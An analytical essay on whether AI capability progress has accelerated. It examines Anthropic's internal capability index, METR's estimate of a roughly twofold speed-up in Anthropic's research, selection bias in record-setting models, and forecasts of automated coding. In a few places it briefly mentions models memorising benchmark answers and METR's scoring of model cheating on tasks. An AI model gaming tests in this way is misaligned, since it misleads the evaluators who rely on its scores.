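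Anthropic next ran ablations, removing whole families of benchmarks or groups of models and recalculating the slope ratio. It reports in the card that these confirmed the ratio was relatively stable. Yet in the card's conclusion on AI research, it writes that the size of the bend varied significantly across the changes it made to test it. Both can be true if the trend bent upward in every variation but more sharply in some than in others. Anthropic did not publish the numbers, so nobody else can judge whether any reasonable choice brought the ratio close to 1.

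Anthropic also ran a walk-forward test to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. For each earlier release date, it refitted the index using only the data available then. New models could well look like breaks, because the first model to do well on a hard benchmark may get too much credit until other models catch up. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had also looked like breaks on their release dates, the break at Mythos Preview would mean little. The card describes the test but gives no ratios from it.

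Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. A different but equally reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The company kept to the benchmarks it was already tracking, which stopped it from choosing tests to suit the result. But a developer tends to track the skills it is trying to improve, so the set may favour its own newest model.

It is reassuring that Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed when Anthropic later used a smaller set of evaluations. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic scored three models on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. Mythos Preview got 158.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 154.1, a gap of 4.2 points, compared with about 4.5 implied by Anthropic's earlier figures.

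### The wrong Sonnet

The first version of the AECI also had a mistake in its scale. Epoch sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points, but Anthropic's first AECI chart gave that score to the improved model released under the same name that October. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch, points out the mistake and says that Anthropic corrected it in the system card for Opus 4.7.

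If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the error stretched the scale. The chart put the improved Sonnet 20 points below GPT-5, the gap meant for the original Sonnet, even though the improved model was closer to GPT-5. Every other distance therefore grew in proportion. Anthropic's rate of progress up to Opus 4.6 was 15.7 points a year on the first chart, 15% higher than the 13.6 on the corrected one. The anchoring error alone would explain this difference if the improved Sonnet's correct score was about 133, though new data may also have contributed.

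The mistake does not affect the slope ratios, because stretching the scale multiplies the earlier and later rates by the same factor. But it causes errors when someone combines figures from the two charts. On the corrected scale, Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead over the trend equals 5.1 months of progress at 13.6 points a year. Dividing the lead by the old rate of 15.7 would give 4.4 months.

### The model that the frontier rule left out

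On 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In that model's system card, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about one point above the line, within the normal scatter, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratios because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, and the frontier rule includes only models that set a record.

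We can roughly estimate how much this matters by placing Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 exactly on the 13.6-point line at their real release dates, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. We then add Opus 4.7 one point above the line.

| Breakpoint | Published ratio | Ratio if only Mythos Preview is off the line | Ratio with Opus 4.7 included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
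| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The ratios in the third column are close to the published ones, even though, by construction, the trend does not change before Mythos Preview. One high score is enough to produce all three ratios, so the three breakpoints are not separate pieces of evidence for acceleration.

Adding Opus 4.7 lowers every ratio, most of all the largest. As the latest point, it has the most leverage.

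A frontier trend describes the best a developer can do, so there is a good argument for leaving out weaker models released later. If Anthropic counted every release, a batch of small, cheap models would look like a collapse in progress. Mythos Preview was also larger than the Opus models. The blogger thezvi argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that it was above the trend because it could use its extra size, and that the gap between it and Opus shows roughly how much that size helped.

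If that is right, Mythos Preview was a one-time jump in capability rather than the start of faster progress. Anthropic gave a similar reason for doubting that AI had sped up its research. It traced the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, who told the company that the models of the time had not helped them significantly.

Two straight lines can't represent a step, so the fit treats any step as a higher rate. Analysts need later models to distinguish a one-off step from a real acceleration. Suppose three more models follow the ninth in the nine-model example, at quarter-year intervals. If the ninth was a one-off step, the new models continue at the old rate, 5.8 points above the old line, and the slope ratio measured from the eighth model falls from 2.7 to 1.3. If the ninth began a real acceleration, the ratio stays at 2.7.

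The frontier rule slows this test down because it keeps a high outlier and discards the ordinary results that would show it to be one. At 13.6 points a year, models on the old trend take about five months to reach a score 5.8 points above it. Until mid-September 2026, an Anthropic model could have been exactly on that trend and still been left out of the calculation. Opus 4.8 was another such model.

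### Why records favour lucky errors

Selecting only record-setters also makes the scores in the series too high on average. A model whose measured score is too low may miss the record and drop out, while one whose score is too high by the same amount stays in.

The size of this bias depends on how far ahead the new model really is. The table assumes that the old record is exact and that the new model's score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, about what Anthropic's June interval for Mythos Preview implies.

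| True lead over the old record | Chance of setting a record | Average error among models that do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | +1.6 |
| 1 point | 69% | +1.0 |
| 3.4 points | 96% | +0.2 |
| 8 points | almost 100% | 0.0 |

When a model that is truly one point better sets a record, it appears two points better on average. The bias almost disappears for large leads, because a model that far ahead would set a record even with bad luck. This bias can't explain much of Mythos Preview's score. For that model, the rule mattered mainly because it excluded Opus 4.7.

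If all records were too high by the same amount, the trend line would move up without getting steeper. It gets steeper if the bias grows over time, and there are two reasons to expect that. Newer models' scores have larger errors, and developers may also release models more often, which makes each true step smaller. At 13.6 points a year, models released a quarter of a year apart differ by 3.4 points, while those released a month apart differ by 1.1. By the reasoning in the table, a company that switched from quarterly to monthly releases would gain about 0.8 points from selection alone.

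In practice the old record may also be too high, and the next model then needs even more luck to beat it. Choosing each model's best effort setting adds to the bias before we apply the frontier rule.

An analyst can reduce the problem by fitting the trend to every flagship model, whether or not it set a record, or by fitting separate lines to models of similar size and price. An analyst can also require a clear lead before counting a model as a new record. Anthropic did something like this in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5, whose 162.1 points were nominally the company's highest score yet. It treated the model as non-frontier because the lead over Claude Mythos 5 was far smaller than the error bars. This was sensible, but it departed from the simple rule. A rule for near-ties works best if the index maker writes it down before seeing the scores.

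### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the industry?

Anthropic's chart compares Mythos Preview only with earlier Claude models. *How good is Mythos?* compares the model with the trend for all developers and finds a much smaller lead.

On the AECI, the post puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It then estimates the model's score on Epoch's public index in three ways:

| Method | Estimated ECI | Lead over the all-developer trend | Uncertainty range |
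|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's code, with the published scores on Epoch's benchmarks | 160.35 | about 1 month | −1 to 3.7 months |
| The same, with SWE-bench Pro replacing SWE-bench Verified and a few benchmarks added | 161.5 | about 2 months | 0.3 to 4.5 months |
| Direct conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 months | −1 to 4 months |

Two of the three ranges include zero, so the public data are compatible with no lead. They are also compatible with a lead of about four months.

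The last row uses Anthropic's own measurement of Mythos Preview, including internal benchmarks, and changes only the scale and the models used for comparison. The lead still shrinks to 1.6 months. Anthropic's choice of benchmarks therefore explains little of the difference between the estimates of five to seven months and those of one or two months. Most of the difference comes from comparing Mythos Preview with all developers' models instead of only Anthropic's.

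Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives Opus 4.6 an ECI of 156 and gives 160 to an OpenAI model released a month later, on 5 March. The industry usually gains little more than one point a month, so Anthropic was behind by more than the difference in release dates explains. By these estimates, Mythos Preview roughly matched a rival model that was already a month old. It therefore appears to bend Anthropic's own trend sharply but to advance the industry's only slightly.

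The better comparison depends on the question. Comparing all developers is better for measuring whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up, because a company that catches up with its rivals has not moved the frontier. Anthropic's safety threshold concerns the pace of its own research, and thezvi considers the comparison within Claude the correct one. But catching up can raise a single company's rate of progress without any help from AI, for example if it trains a larger model or adopts a method that its rivals already use.

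Even the smaller lead depends partly on a few benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* includes a leave-one-out check on its second estimate, in which SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, mattered most. Removing it lowers the score by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress. It was also the good-quality benchmark on which Mythos Preview did best, about three months ahead of the trend. The post casts doubt on whether that result is entirely clean, because Anthropic's own analysis found more signs of memorised answers on SWE-bench Pro than on the older SWE-bench Verified.

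Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, well above the ceiling of about 84% implied by OpenAI's audit, so it must have passed more than half of the problems that the audit found faulty. The post suggests that it had memorised some solutions, while Anthropic says that memorisation was not the main reason for the model's gains. The score was about ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend, mostly because earlier scores had stalled for almost a year. A single result like this can produce an apparent leap in an index that includes the benchmark, so the post also reports results without it.

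The release date is open to dispute here too. The post dates other models from general availability, but it dates Mythos Preview from its announcement, when only selected partners could use it. Four weeks later the model was still not generally available, so by that measure its estimated lead of one to two months would have been largely or entirely gone. General availability is the right measure for customers waiting to use the model, but a poor measure of how quickly Anthropic's research was moving, since the company held the model back because of its capabilities.

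## Have the reported accelerations survived robustness checks?

The two best-known reports of faster AI progress have held up better on whether progress sped up than on how much. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and progress also sped up on two of the three other measures it later examined. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled after October 2025, although one of METR's alternative analyses put the increase at only about 10%.

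### The bend of April 2024

Epoch's original analysis, with data up to December 2025, put the increase at about 90%, to 15 ECI points a year. The earlier rate must therefore have been about eight. Figures like these come from a two-piece fit, in which two straight lines meet at a breakpoint:

index = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − breakpoint)

Here t is time in years, a is the starting level, b is the earlier rate and d is the extra rate after the breakpoint. The slope ratio is (b + d) / b, which is about 1.9 when b is 8 and d is 7. The usual way to choose the breakpoint is to fit the two lines with the break at each date in the series and keep the date with the smallest squared error.

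Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because a single line is just the case in which d is zero. The analyst therefore has to charge the bend for its extra complexity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a follow-up to the original analysis, does this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a least-squares fit, it is:

BIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + k × ln n

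In this score, n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted parameters, and the fit with the lower score is preferred. Adding a bend to the line adds two parameters, a second rate and the date when the rate changes. With 20 models, a line with a bend has to cut the squared error by at least 26% to score better than a single straight line.

An acceleration as large as the one Epoch reported should easily meet that threshold. If an index rises by eight points a year for two years and then by 15 a year for two more, the best single line is 3.5 points too low at both ends and 3.5 points too high in the middle. If individual models also scatter around the true trend by about two points, allowing a bend roughly halves the squared error. The BIC can still be too lenient, because trying many dates for the bend makes it more likely that random scatter will look like a bend at one of them.

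The date of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after Epoch's breakpoint. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. If they caused the acceleration, Epoch's breakpoint seems too early.

But two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump. Suppose scores jumped by three points in September and then rose by 15 points a year instead of eight. Extended backwards, the later line would cross the earlier one in April, about five months before the jump. The breakpoint is therefore compatible with a cause that began in September.

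### Four measures and eight curves

In the follow-up, Epoch looked for the same acceleration in four measures.

| Measure | What it is built from | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | The TH1.1 tasks | Yes |
| Combined Math Index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | No |

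Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. They included a single line, a line with an optional breakpoint, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were smooth curves that keep getting steeper, and the most extreme reaches infinity on a finite date.

Epoch then compared the curves by how well they predicted models they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and checked the predictions against later scores. It repeated this to the end of the series, adding one model and refitting the curves each time. The main test was the typical error over the following six months. A curve that bends only to follow noise tends to do badly on this test.

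Across the three measures that had sped up, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so their line was steeper even though the fit allowed for a one-off jump. However, several of the smooth curves also fit well on each measure alone, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

The test makes the winning curve look slightly better than it should, because Epoch knew in 2026 that reasoning models mattered. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to start a new trend line for them.

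Epoch also varied which models it counted. One version of each series included only the record-setters. Another included all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and so kept models like Claude Opus 4.7 that the frontier rule drops. Two more versions converted the records into daily values, one of them to prevent frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

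The choice among accelerating curves was more sensitive to removing data. Epoch removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily series, and checked whether a different curve came first. A curve joined the list of best performers if it overtook the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 or fewer models, overtaking it in one trial was enough, so the list is generous.

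WeirdML is the exception, and there are two plausible reasons. The first is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, which is not what developers have recently trained them for. If the first is right, the acceleration is real but narrower than the ECI suggests. The second is a lack of data, since the series covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. Five models spread evenly over a year, with a scatter of two points, would determine the earlier rate only to within about five points a year either way. That uncertainty is nearly as large as the increase in the ECI's rate.

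The 2024 acceleration also came mainly from one company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) separated the ECI by developer and found that OpenAI's progress had accelerated in 2024 while Anthropic's had not. OpenAI then led for a while, so its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's own acceleration came in late 2025 and appears in both the public ECI and Anthropic's internal data.

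### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR had much better access to that internal data than any earlier outside analyst. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equal to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

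METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth before. When Anthropic published its first slope ratios in April, a single new model was enough to produce them. By November there were many more models after the breakpoint, several of them unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, from August and September, and Model 4, from September and October. METR also identified an old model, Unreleased 2022.

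The result depends noticeably on the analysis:

| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise them) |

The 95% interval covers random error within one method, and the second row shows the effect of changing the method. Nearly all the extra uncertainty is on the low side. The last row also draws on evidence other than the AECI, and it applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade.

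The acceleration appears even without the unreleased models, but including them raises the estimate. thezvi notes that adding the latest internal models took it from about 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. He also thinks the internal scores make it untenable to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that nothing else had changed. One could argue that from the public models alone, though he was always sceptical.

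A jump may still account for part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways, including with public models only and with Opus models only. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data quite well. The exercise was informal, and 1.63 lies inside METR's interval.

The internal models may add less evidence than their number suggests. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. In the same post, dprkay interprets each pair as two versions of one underlying model. If so, a fit that treats them as separate observations counts the same advance twice, and its interval will be too narrow.

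Unreleased models also have no release date. An analyst could date them from the end of training, but a series usually dates public models by their release, which may come months later. Suppose an index gains 29 points in a year, the later rate that dprkay reads from METR's chart. Dating the newest model two months earlier would shorten the period to ten months and raise the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one from 1.9 to about 2.3. The analyst therefore needs to date every model by the same event.

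Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

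Readers can redraw the AECI chart and try other trend lines, as dprkay did, but they can't check whether the internal benchmarks suit Anthropic's newest models or examine most of the evidence on causes. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and its researchers disagreed about it.

### How the estimate changed during 2026

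Anthropic's published position moved back and forth during the year. In April, its slope ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.28. In a public report in August, the company described AI's boost to its research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

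METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The figure is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice.

The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. Later estimates were 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card and 1.9 from METR. These three figures do not establish a trend, because the first is a lower limit and the other two share most of their data. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 reflects a few added models more than a change in Anthropic's pace over a few weeks.

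The later estimates do protect against a single outlier. If Mythos Preview had simply been an unusually good model, the ratio should have fallen back towards 1 as ordinary models followed it. It fell from its April high of 4.28 but stayed well above 1. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

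### What caused the acceleration?

A slope ratio measures how much faster an index is rising, whatever the reason. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. That rules out an obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, since models trained with more compute usually perform better. Better data, more staff or new training methods could still explain it.

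nostalgebraist's alternative is that Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled when it adopted this method, and nobody credited coding agents with that, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, about a year later. The industry as a whole has not sped up twice, as one might expect if AI assistance had added a second acceleration on top of the first.

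This is a good reason to doubt any argument that infers AI assistance directly from the bend. Assistance could still have been important since then, because the causes could have changed while the rate stayed high. A late change of training method should produce one bend and then a steady rate, whereas if AI is driving the research, the rate should keep rising as the AI improves, unless something else holds it back. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further. For now, nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since Anthropic's bend, though the data are sparse and noisy.

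Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Their analysis does not establish how much AI itself contributed.

Staff reports suggest that AI is contributing to the acceleration, but they are hard to convert into a rate of progress. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if that were accurate, it would not make the company 12 times as fast. If half of the work went 12 times as fast and the other half didn't change, the whole would speed up by a factor of about 1.8. This happens to be close to METR's estimate, but the half is an assumption, and changing it could give any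 factor from 1 to 12.

### A threshold inside the interval

METR's interval for the AECI, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes values well below and well above the twofold speed-up in Anthropic's policy threshold, so we can't tell from the data whether Anthropic has crossed it. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is between about 40% and 56%, depending on the shape we assume.

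The threshold applies only to the speed-up that AI causes, so it is harder to reach than the total ratio suggests. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. On the same assumption, the total ratio would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled the rate, which is still within METR's interval.

The outcome depends on which number the company compares with the threshold. The table assumes that the interval scales in proportion to the estimate.

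| Rule for declaring the threshold crossed | Estimate needed | Met at 1.9? |
|---|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval reaches 2 | about 1.4 | Yes |
| The estimate itself reaches 2 | 2.0 | No |
| The lower end of the interval reaches 2 | about 2.5 | No |

The last rule would give few false alarms, but it would not trigger until progress had probably been running at well over twice the old rate. That makes it a poor early warning, because being late is much worse than a false alarm, which mostly leads to extra caution. The first rule is better for this purpose, though it would often trigger too soon. A company should choose between them before it sees the estimate, because the interval is so wide that the company could otherwise pick the rule that gives the answer it prefers.

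METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. Neither view depends on the ratio being exactly 2.0.

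### Could another scale remove the acceleration?

Comparing rates assumes that a point near the top of an index represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. If it doesn't, the scale can create or hide an acceleration. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 130, 140 and 150. The table shows their scores converted to two other scales that keep the models in the same order.

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Second gain divided by first |
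|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 130 | 140 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Doubles every five points | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Square root of the points above 130 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Progress is steady on the first scale, accelerates on the second and slows on the third. The second scale is plausible. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, so that row could show time horizons of one, four and 16 hours. Progress that looks steady on the ECI would then appear to accelerate sharply when measured in hours.

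Rescaling the scores could remove Anthropic's acceleration in the same way. If each point above the company's October 2025 level counted for about half as much as a point below it, its rate of progress would hardly have changed. A company's record scores only ever rise, so the newest models in that series are also the highest-scoring ones. Anthropic's scores alone therefore can't show whether its progress sped up or whether each point represents a smaller improvement at the top of the scale. Restating the result as "two years of progress in one" doesn't help, because it relies on the same points.

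Comparing companies that reached the same scores at different times can help show whether an acceleration comes from the scale itself. If the units shrink above a certain score, every developer's line should bend upwards at that score. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's line bent in 2024, at a lower score than Anthropic's did in late 2025. OpenAI's line then stayed roughly straight as its scores kept rising. A fixed distortion of the scale would have bent OpenAI's line again at about the score where Anthropic's bent. The data are noisy enough to hide a small second bend, but one caused by the units shrinking by nearly half should be visible.

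Modest errors in the shape of Epoch's S-curve can change METR's estimate of 1.9, but they are unlikely to reverse its direction. If points at the top of the scale were worth 10% less than points lower down, the estimate would fall to 1.7. Removing the acceleration entirely would take a reduction of almost half. METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, is less robust, and a 10% reduction would remove nearly all of the acceleration it shows.

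The objection is strongest against precise claims. Nobody has shown that equal ECI gains represent equal gains in usefulness, so the threshold of 2 is uncertain too. This is a reason to doubt any argument that depends on whether the ratio is 1.8 or 2.1.

### Do the indices confirm one another?

Epoch found an acceleration in three measures that are not independent of each other. METR's time horizons are an input to the ECI, and FrontierMath counts towards both the ECI and the Combined Math Index. The AECI, which METR relied on at Anthropic, uses Epoch's software and much of Epoch's public data. An error in a shared input or in the shared S-curve could therefore show up in several indices at once and look like confirmation.

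Statisticians can express the loss as a smaller effective number of measurements:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of measures and r is the correlation between their errors. Three measures count as three independent measures if r is zero, as 1.5 if r is 0.5, and as 1.25 if r is 0.7. Nobody has measured r for these indices, but it is unlikely to be near zero because they share tests and models.

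METR's time horizons contribute too little to the ECI to explain the 2024 acceleration. An extra seven points a year adds up to almost 12 points over the 20 months to December 2025. If a model has ten equally weighted results, its time horizon alone could add that much only by overstating the model's capability by more than 100 points, which is over five times the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

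The larger problem, as Epoch points out, is that the three accelerating measures all concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have trained models heavily in both fields because a program can check the answers and reward correct ones. All three measures could be accurate about those fields and still overstate progress elsewhere. The same caveat applies to the AECI, although METR notes that it has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

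Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months with METR's new tasks, about half the seven months in METR's original paper. This is a partial check on the reported accelerations, since one of similar size appears with a rebuilt task suite. However, the two figures cover different periods, and most of the new tasks are also graded automatically.

OpenAI has published a measure of its models, perplexity, that uses no benchmark questions. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The ECI began rising faster during the flat period. That fits Epoch's explanation, since reasoning training happens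 after the stage at which perplexity is measured.

The later improvement suggests that OpenAI's recent progress does not come only from training for benchmarks. But different models divide text into different units, which can change their perplexity, and OpenAI had little unseen text to test the models on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

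Evidence from ordinary work gives less support to a general acceleration. Naam used OpenAI's records to estimate the length of research task on which its agents succeed 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The records cover only a few months at one company, and staff may have given the agents harder tasks over that period. But they are among the few published figures on AI progress that don't depend on a choice of benchmarks.

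## How does an error in an index carry into a forecast?

If an index puts the newest model too high, every forecast date becomes earlier by the same number of months. Overstating the pace of progress shifts distant dates much more than near ones. Suppose the true doubling time of METR's time horizon is six months and a forecaster uses four. A target seven doublings away then seems 14 months closer than it is, and a target 14 doublings away seems 28 months closer.

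### From two days' work to a year's

The simplest forecast assumes that horizons keep doubling at a constant pace:

time to target = doubling time × log2(target / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. METR thought sixteen hours was the longest horizon that TH1.1 could measure reliably. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or almost exactly seven doublings.

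| Doubling time | Models it covers | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024, TH1.1 | 17-fold | 620 days |
| 131 days | Since 2023, TH1.1 | 7-fold | 913 days |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 3.6-fold | about 1,370 days |

All three doubling times come from the same METR table of January 2026, and they differ because each measures the trend from a different starting year. If the best model had a 16-hour horizon in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, they imply a 2,000-hour horizon in December 2027, October 2028 or around New Year 2030. Each doubling time is a fair summary of its own period, so a forecaster who picks one is guessing that future progress will resemble that period.

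*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the TH1.1 results, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 also equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. At that pace, the seven doublings would take about 25 months.

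### Wrong level or wrong rate

If METR overestimates a model's time horizon by a factor of two, a forecast that starts from that model gives a date one doubling time too early, whether the target is 100 hours or 100,000 hours.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 to 270 hours, or 4.6 doublings, depending on how METR scores cheating. With a doubling time of four months, the choice of estimate moves a forecast by about 18 months. Most disputes about single models involve far smaller differences.

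A surprising new model can affect both the level and the rate. Suppose eight models came out three months apart, with horizons that doubled exactly every four months. A ninth comes out three months later with a horizon twice as long as the trend predicts. The table shows the forecasts for two targets, seven and fourteen doublings above the old trend line.

| How the forecaster treats the ninth model | Seven doublings | Fourteen doublings |
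|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 28 months | 56 months |
| Starts from its horizon but keeps the old doubling time | 24 months | 52 months |
| Refits the line and starts from the line | 24 months | 50 months |
| Refits the line and starts from the model's horizon | 22 months | 48 months |

Refitting shortens the doubling time from 4 to 3.7 months. The forecast in the last row counts the ninth model's unexpectedly long horizon twice, in the starting point and in the rate. If that horizon was a measurement error, the forecast is off by six months for the nearer target and eight months for the farther one. Starting from the fitted line is safer unless there is evidence that later models will keep the whole gain.

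### What moved the April forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses METR's horizons to predict when AI will automate programming. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Three of the changes came from METR's data:

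- The group switched to TH1.1, which showed a faster trend than the previous suite.
- It added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend. Together with the new suite and further analysis, they led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

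The basic formula gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 12.3 doublings short of three working years. Those doublings would take 68 months at 5.5 months each, or 49 months at four months each. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another six months. The new rate therefore shortened the forecast about three times as much as the new requirement. The group's own dates are earlier than these because its model also includes AI speeding up AI development.

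Opus 4.6 influenced both the rate and the requirement used in the forecast. That is legitimate if the model revealed something new about what programming requires, but if its results were unusually lucky, that luck affected both the rate and the requirement.

### Hours, uplift and revenue

In August the group added two other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how quickly the doubling time will shrink.

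Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give a forecast of 21 months, or May 2028. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

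| Estimate changed | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Present uplift of 1.7 | 24 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time of 2 months | 8.5 |

The forecast barely depends on the required uplift, which is an advantage over the time horizon method, but it is very sensitive to the present uplift if that is close to 1. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on the present uplift. The figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

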